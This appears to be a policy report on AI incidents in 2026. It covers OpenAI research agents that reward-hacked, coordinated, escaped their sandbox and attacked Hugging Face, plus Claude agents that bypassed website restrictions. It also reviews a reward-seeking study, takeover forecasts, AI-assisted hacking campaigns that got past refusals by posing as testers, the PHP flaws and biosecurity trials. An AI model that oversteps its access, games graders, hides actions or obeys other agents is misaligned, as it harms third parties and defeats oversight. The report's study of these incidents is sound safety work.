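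After the discovery, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release, including GPT-6 Astra, which it planned to release next. By late August, some research was resuming under new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

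### Why the agents did it

Reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, means earning a reward without doing the task as its designer intended. In an old example from OpenAI, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. The July agents had learned more elaborate versions. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made the model more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

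Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. The sensible response would have been to report such tasks as impossible and stop. But the research model's training had rewarded persistence, and OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products do. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

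Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They kept going because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

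The agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI had trained its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool had found their own ways to cooperate and earned rewards for it. On the July message board, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

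In one case, an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents' misbehaviour was far from independent, so testing one agent alone would have been a poor way to predict what hundreds would do together. Some agents also tried to hide their actions, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

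Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one intended flaw. They also found that the agents discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. The agents had therefore not simply misunderstood their instructions, and by Shah and colleagues' definition this is misalignment rather than a mistake.

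### Training and the wish to please the grader

The agents put days of effort into satisfying a check that did not exist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study of an older OpenAI model, suggests how training could produce such behaviour. It examines "reward-seeking", in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions, so the two can be told apart only when the grader rewards something else.

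Højmark and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research or OpenAI, created such a conflict artificially. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, since a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

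In one experiment the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended more on the grader's preferences. It had not simply become more dishonest, since it kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured honesty. A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A version trained in reward hacking shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

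The promise experiment compares only two stages of training, and the trend was stronger on some coding tasks than on others. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, though that training may not fully solve the problem. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets the same reward as a model with the intended goals, so training cannot penalise the difference. It could also do well on safety tests but behave differently once it concluded that nobody was scoring it.

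The July agents' intense focus on the scorer looks much like reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues tested a different model, and Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions on the open internet. In one, a model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's, because an agent that attacks a target it has been told is simulated is doing roughly what its developer asked. Even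 so, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic later backed away from a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Misconfiguration does not explain most of this behaviour. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* identifies persistence as the common pattern, since Claude usually worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. OpenAI's agents had shown the same tendency, but Claude's actions were much smaller in scale and involved no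 large group of agents. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

One case looks more like a mistake. While performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample text. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

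Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that OpenAI confirmed in September that its own agents had interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Two judgements about safety

In October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This reassurance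 is limited because it will weaken as the models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests before release can change what a company sells. Such tests would not have prevented the July intrusion, because the main model involved was never a candidate for release.

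### A warning or a lapse in security

OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, giving her personal view after the investigation, was more alarmed. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, frontier agents could probably keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could tamper with the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and its future models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too.

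This is a forecast, and every step after the first requires agents with a lasting aim of their own. The July agents were trying to pass a test. They made little effort to hide from people, and most stopped attacking Hugging Face within days. Cotra answers that later agents might hide better, in which case the world may not get another warning this clear. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

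The other reading is that OpenAI failed at ordinary security. Many separate jobs shared one set of credentials for the package server. Staff saw the warnings and let the test continue, and the safeguards that protect customers were off. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls the company's initial announcement public relations first and an admission of fault second. A developer does have an interest in presenting a lapse as proof of its models' power.

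The lapses explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why hundreds of agents attacked a company unrelated to their task, many after noting that they had no permission. Good security would probably have prevented the damage, but the models would have had the same tendencies, and OpenAI might not have learned of them. A hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven, and one agent was enough to find the first credentials.

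### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

The intrusion was not a loss of control, if that means a situation that is extremely hard or impossible to reverse. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it detected the agents, and by 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving the research model's family.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. The reviewers asked whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible" on present evidence, and gave reward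 hacking and strategic deception the same rating. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and the evidence weighed somewhat against situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of losing control. The main weakness of the evidence was that most studies used artificial settings. The review is also partly out of date, since it covers only models available up to mid-2025. The July intrusion provides some of the missing evidence on reward hacking, because the agents did real damage to a company that had no part in the test. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation or replication. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. A government that waited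 for strong evidence of those properties might get it only from an accident.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably attain them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and one party can lose it while another keeps it. By that standard, Hugging Face did lose some control over its servers on 11 July, and OpenAI lost control of its test. The definition describes the events well, but it would be a poor trigger for emergency powers because, as the paper acknowledges, losses of this kind have existed for a long time.

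### What a policy would have had to do before any release

Since the research model was never going on sale, a policy to prevent the intrusion would have had to cover training and internal testing. It would also have had to be in force by May 2026, when agents began leaving notes for one another.

Before the July test, a safety policy would have had to require someone outside the research team to check that the sandbox could hold models of this ability. The same review could have asked whether the tasks were solvable and whether an agent could stop without penalty. These questions were reasonable at the time because ExploitGym had suggested that some tasks might be impossible.

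The policy would have had to require monitoring throughout the test. To measure the most a model can do, a developer has to turn off the filters that make it refuse, but the developer can still watch what the model does. Someone also needed the authority and the duty to stop the run once agents had left their environment. The best opportunity to stop it came with the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack. A rule like OpenAI's present 30-minute limit would not have been enough that day if staff could confirm that an alert was real and still dismiss it as harmless. The policy would have had to treat unauthorised access as sufficient reason to stop, and forbid a restart until someone had explained how the agents got out.

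Outsiders would have needed a way to check all this. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment METR ran of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies took part by choice. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish the July details either. A duty to report incidents would have helped other companies prepare, but it could not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over.

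OpenAI says its new controls took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Applying these requirements to every small experiment would burden researchers whose models pose little danger, so a policy could limit them to capable models that use tools, as OpenAI now does with its monitoring rule. A threshold set at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have covered both models that attacked Hugging Face.

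## Models sold to the public: AI-assisted hacking and restricted release

Customers who buy access to a model can use it to attack other people's computers. From 2025 onwards, spies, criminals and activists used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for hacking, and large campaigns seemed to need fewer and fewer people. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it off general sale and gave selected defenders a head start.

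### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

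The group's operators chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The percentage is a measure of labour and a poor guide to who controlled the operation, because the operation depended on decisions people made in those few minutes.

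Claude's errors slowed the group down. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators said they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with phishing emails. Anthropic caught the group because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims, which is a long time given that an agent can empty a database in an afternoon.

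### Nine government agencies in Mexico

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a hacking campaign used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of citizens' records. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* (2026) attributes the intrusions to one hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group.

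Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the remote commands on the agencies' computers. The attacker wrote the instructions in Spanish and at first claimed to be in a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) adds that the attacker asked Claude to find weaknesses, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft. The stolen data included tax and voter information.

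Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, made the intrusions public in February. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026), Gambit worked from recovered forensic material and withheld its full report until 10 April so that the victims could respond. Gambit has a commercial interest in the threat, but its evidence does not depend on an AI company's account of its own customers. This independence is useful because Anthropic's accounts are hard to check. The National (2026) quotes a social media complaint that Anthropic publishes unverifiable claims and the media repeat them.

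The 75 percent in Mexico and the 80 to 90 percent in the espionage campaign measure different things, so we can't compare them to see whether AI was taking over more of the work. The change in who could carry out such attacks is clearer. In 2025 a well-resourced state group broke into a handful of organisations, and a few months later one person or a few people broke into nine.

### Students, criminals and an activist

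Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hacking campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how varied the attackers had become.

| Attackers | What the AI did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | Ran much of the phishing, organised stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had recognised | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
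| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock and gathered information on foreign governments | Built the system and took part in intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Did nearly all the work in one campaign against a software provider and its customers | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Data from about 200 customers of that provider |
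| Russian-speaking criminal | Tested and attacked websites without supervision | Set the scope of each attack and sought payment | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
| French-speaking activist | Scouted targets, helped write tools and reviewed code | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Inside access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Anthropic found the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and shared its findings with authorities. It gives little detail on what first alerted it in these cases, so outsiders cannot judge how many similar campaigns it might have missed.

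Anthropic concludes that intent now separates states from lone attackers better than sophistication does. The best evidence is the activist, who worked alone to build a searchable database that exposed people connected with a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. The students are weaker evidence that AI turns novices into experts, because they were studying computing and one had already interned at a security company. Anthropic also chose these cases as its most notable, and nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI.

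The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites, and the students' group found several unknown flaws in a security product. Defenders have no fix available for an unknown flaw, even if it is of a familiar type. The company states that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, which is true only if "technique" means a broad type of attack.

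Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it shows what known attackers use AI for, but not how common attackers are.

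Several attackers also avoided account checks by using someone else's account, so their requests appeared to come from a customer the developer had already approved. The activist worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. ShinyHunters affiliates used their victims' keys to attack others.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

All the hacking in the September report involved Anthropic's less capable models. On 7 April 2026, the company had announced a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports Anthropic's explanation that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model this good at security research. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws,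 including some in every major operating system and web browser. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was justified.

About 50 organisations received access through Project Glasswing. WaveSpeedAI, a vendor that writes about the model, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Choosing these organisations makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, because a fix to a browser or an operating system reaches everyone who installs the update. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

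Each of those 10,000 flaws found stays dangerous until someone writes a repair and users install it. Finding flaws faster than people can repair them could even increase the danger, because knowledge of any unrepaired flaw can leak.

Outsiders can check some of the model's results more easily than others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to the specialist blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer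 can check a formal proof of it, but an expert still has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. These checks can confirm particular discoveries, but they do not measure how well the model would attack a well-defended network, which matters more for deciding who should have access to it.

The complete restriction did not last long. According to mythos.one (2026), a personal website about the model, on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a related public model that passes high-risk requests to a less capable one. Only vetted partners received the more permissive version, Mythos 5. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to sell its Astra model widely but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

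Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models up to August. Vetting and safeguards may be the reason, but few people could use Mythos, Fable had been on sale for only about two months, and the company could count only the misuse it detected. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. When access is limited, attackers can still try to get in through any partner or supplier, so one with weak security could defeat the restriction.

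### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A restricted release is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. The largest public trial of this idea involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites.

An outside audit in 2024 had found the first signs of a flaw in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory, but the maintainers could not find a way to exploit it or a satisfactory fix. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has admitted a "structural failure" in its decision-making and resources. Its developers feared publishing a faulty fix, and the work stalled repeatedly. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that the foundation has one full-time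 employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request. By 11 August, one of its researchers had shown that an attacker could use the old fault to take control of a server without logging in. OpenAI's researchers reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another route on 24 August. Wiz's researchers told Help Net Security, in *PHP2Shell* (2026), that the attack was at the edge of what people could have worked out unaided. But the consultant Daniel Card notes, in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), that a human decided where the AI should look.

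The discoveries came so close together that attackers with similar tools might soon have made them too, which would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But finding the flaws first was not enough, because repairing PHP required major changes to the engine and took two months. Meanwhile, the foundation also used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's tools to check reports and group those with the same cause.

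The plan was to release the repair on 22 October, but the secret did not hold.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces that it will release the repair a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its demonstration attack |
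| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company with early access, publishes software containing the repair |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the repair to everyone |

The times come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which draws on the foundation's account. Chainguard's release gave attackers more than six hours to compare the repaired software with the old version and work out what changed, while most users had no repair to install.

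British officials advised organisations to consider disconnecting any system they could not fix immediately. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites down. Australia's cyber security agency also took down its site, which carried its advice on the flaws. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours of disclosure. Amazon had seen the first attempts four days before the fix came out, so either information had leaked before then or an attacker had found the flaws independently.

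By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, partly because a method that works in a laboratory often fails on real servers, which owners build and configure in different ways. Many people also circulated AI-generated attack programs that they lacked the expertise to make work, according to Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) described the first confirmed success, against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to attract attackers.

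Skilled attackers had more success than those early reports suggested. On 23 and 24 October, a suspected Chinese state group broke into 25 firewall and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and gained lasting access to a network affiliated with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the firewalls' manufacturer confirmed the findings on 29 October. Further attacks on another company's security products began the next day, some using destructive tools. Three weeks after the repair, ITPro counted millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, but Card warned that earlier break-ins might still be discovered.

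### Whether AI favours attack or defence

In the PHP case, AI helped both sides. It let defenders find a dangerous flaw first and gave them two months to prepare. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the possibility that without AI nobody would have found a way to exploit the flaw, in which case AI created the danger it then helped remove. This objection has some force, since people had known about the flaw for two years without managing to exploit it. But it would justify leaving such flaws alone only if nobody else would use AI to look for them, and by 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

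The defenders' advantage also ended unevenly. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of about 50 million exposed servers still lacked the October repair. Nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. A large company that updates automatically may therefore be safer than before AI, while a town council with an old website is in more danger. The Russian espionage group creates a different problem, because security products that recognise known malware are less useful when an agent can rebuild the malware each time they detect it.

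In August, technology companies signed an open letter predicting more attacks, and more complicated ones, over the following months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they also expected AI to give defenders new ways to repair weaknesses. Both predictions can be right. The evidence so far suggests that AI favours whoever can act fastest on a newly discovered weakness. This is often the attacker, who needs only one method that works and doesn't have to keep websites running.

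### Weaknesses that a quick update cannot repair

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement on OpenAI's website, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the American government first, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

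A weak cryptographic method is harder to fix than a faulty program because it may need replacing in every product and service that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their own systems to the newer standards and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations with old equipment will probably take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an adversary could record messages now and read them later, and no future update would protect those messages.

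Secrecy prevents the public from checking the companies' claim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", so the public has more than the companies' word that they are serious. But engineers elsewhere still have to decide which systems to replace first without knowing exactly what is wrong. Anthropic published its July results in full because they affected no system in use. Publishing the December methods could have given attackers a tool long before most people could defend themselves, so withholding them for a time seems reasonable. The case for secrecy weakens as the migration proceeds, or if another laboratory makes the same discovery. The companies concede that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

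### Who decides whom to protect

A company that limits a model to chosen defenders also decides who has to wait. Anthropic's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. They could use the model for months to find flaws in their own software, while a hospital, a small software firm or a Mexican tax office could not. Nobody elected Anthropic to make this choice, and an organisation it turns down has no obvious way to appeal. Anthropic also has a financial interest, since its partners may be customers or investors, and having a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the models it does sell.

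The usual reply is that people outside Project Glasswing also benefit when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw. This is true for widely used software if people install the repairs, but it doesn't help protect a program that an agency wrote for itself. A general release in April would have given access to the model to both the hospital and the people who attacked Mexico. Hospitals tend to have fewer spare engineers than software companies, so many of them would probably have been worse off.

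Governments have also influenced these decisions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company suspended access to Mythos 5 and later, when export controls ended, restored it to a group of American organisations with the government's approval. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), only American organisations could use Mythos 5's successor in September. This makes decisions about access more accountable to Americans but less accountable to people elsewhere. Foreign governments may also worry that the National Security Agency learned of the cryptographic weaknesses before they did, since the agency spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones.

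The objection is therefore a sound criticism of who decides, but a weaker argument against restricting release at all. Public criteria, an appeal to someone outside the company and reserved places for poorly funded defenders would answer much of it. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). That would help some of those left out, but a company can withdraw a subsidy at any time.

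### What a policy would have had to do before and after sale

A policy on vetting users could have hindered the 2025 espionage campaign only if it had been in force by that summer. Developers would have had to check the identity and purpose of customers who wanted an agent to carry out sustained attacks, and ask for evidence that the target's owner had agreed. The attackers in both that campaign and the Mexican intrusions posed as legitimate testers, and such checks could have exposed them. The checks should cover only the riskiest uses, because applying them to every question about security would shut out students and independent researchers who do useful work.

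Vetting would not have stopped the activist with stolen keys. The policy would also have needed to make developers monitor approved accounts for sudden changes in behaviour and warn likely victims within hours. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a warning after a ten-day investigation would have come too late.

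Rules for giving defenders advance notice should have existed before Anthropic chose its first partners in April 2026. They should have defined who qualifies for early access, with priority for people who maintain widely used software and for essential services that write their own software. They should also have given organisations under attack a fast way to get the same tools, which Hugging Face lacked in July.

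Time to patch depends on money and staff as much as on secrecy. PHP needed the money in 2024, when the first signs of the fault appeared. In October 2026, every company that received the repair early should have faced a penalty if it broke the common release time. Hosting companies and public bodies also needed a deadline for installing the repair and a plan for replacing software too old to receive it.

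A developer could widen access to a model's strongest hacking abilities in stages, as operators of critical systems install the repairs. The wait would need a fixed limit, because other developers will reach the same abilities and attackers will not wait for the slowest operators to finish. For cryptography, governments would have had to schedule and fund the move to the new standards years before December 2026. The new standards are meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break older methods and expose messages recorded earlier, so governments already had a reason to hurry.

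## Biological weapons: what trials of AI assistance show

Biology is the standard example of catastrophic misuse, and laws on frontier AI name biological weapons when they define catastrophic risk. One reason is that a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a small group could harm far more people than it could reach directly. Another is that protecting a population against a new disease usually takes far longer than repairing a faulty program, which defenders can often do in weeks. Researchers have begun to test whether AI makes a biological attack easier. Models now outscore virologists on written questions, but the largest laboratory trial found that 2025 models gave beginners little help.

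### Knowledge and the other barriers

Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which are hard to come by, and must also find out whether the product works. Much of the skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down.

The attacker has to overcome every barrier, so the effect of AI depends on how many of them it lowers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four independent barriers and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past each. The overall chance of success is 0.16 percent. It would rise to 0.8 percent if AI removed one barrier completely, and to about 2.6 percent if AI instead doubled the chance at each barrier. A model that helps somewhat with every barrier could therefore be more dangerous than one that supplies perfect knowledge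 and nothing else.

### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, but a high score does not mean that a model could guide someone through an attack from start to finish.

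OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The questions are hard enough that the experts averaged only 22.1 percent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 56 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Scores from different developers are not always comparable. Reflection, for example, left out the questions that require images, which make up 172 of the 279 in the version it describes.

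Other tests measure what AI agents can do at a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and getting past the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running code from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. This is better evidence than a quiz score because the code worked in a physical experiment, but the researchers had supplied the robot and a well-defined job.

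The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices attempted eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an advantage survives in a "wet" laboratory, where people handle real cells and chemicals. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to both AI and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

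From late June to late August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them laboratory safety and gave them four hours of training in using AI, but no instruction in the tasks. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all with their safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

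| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

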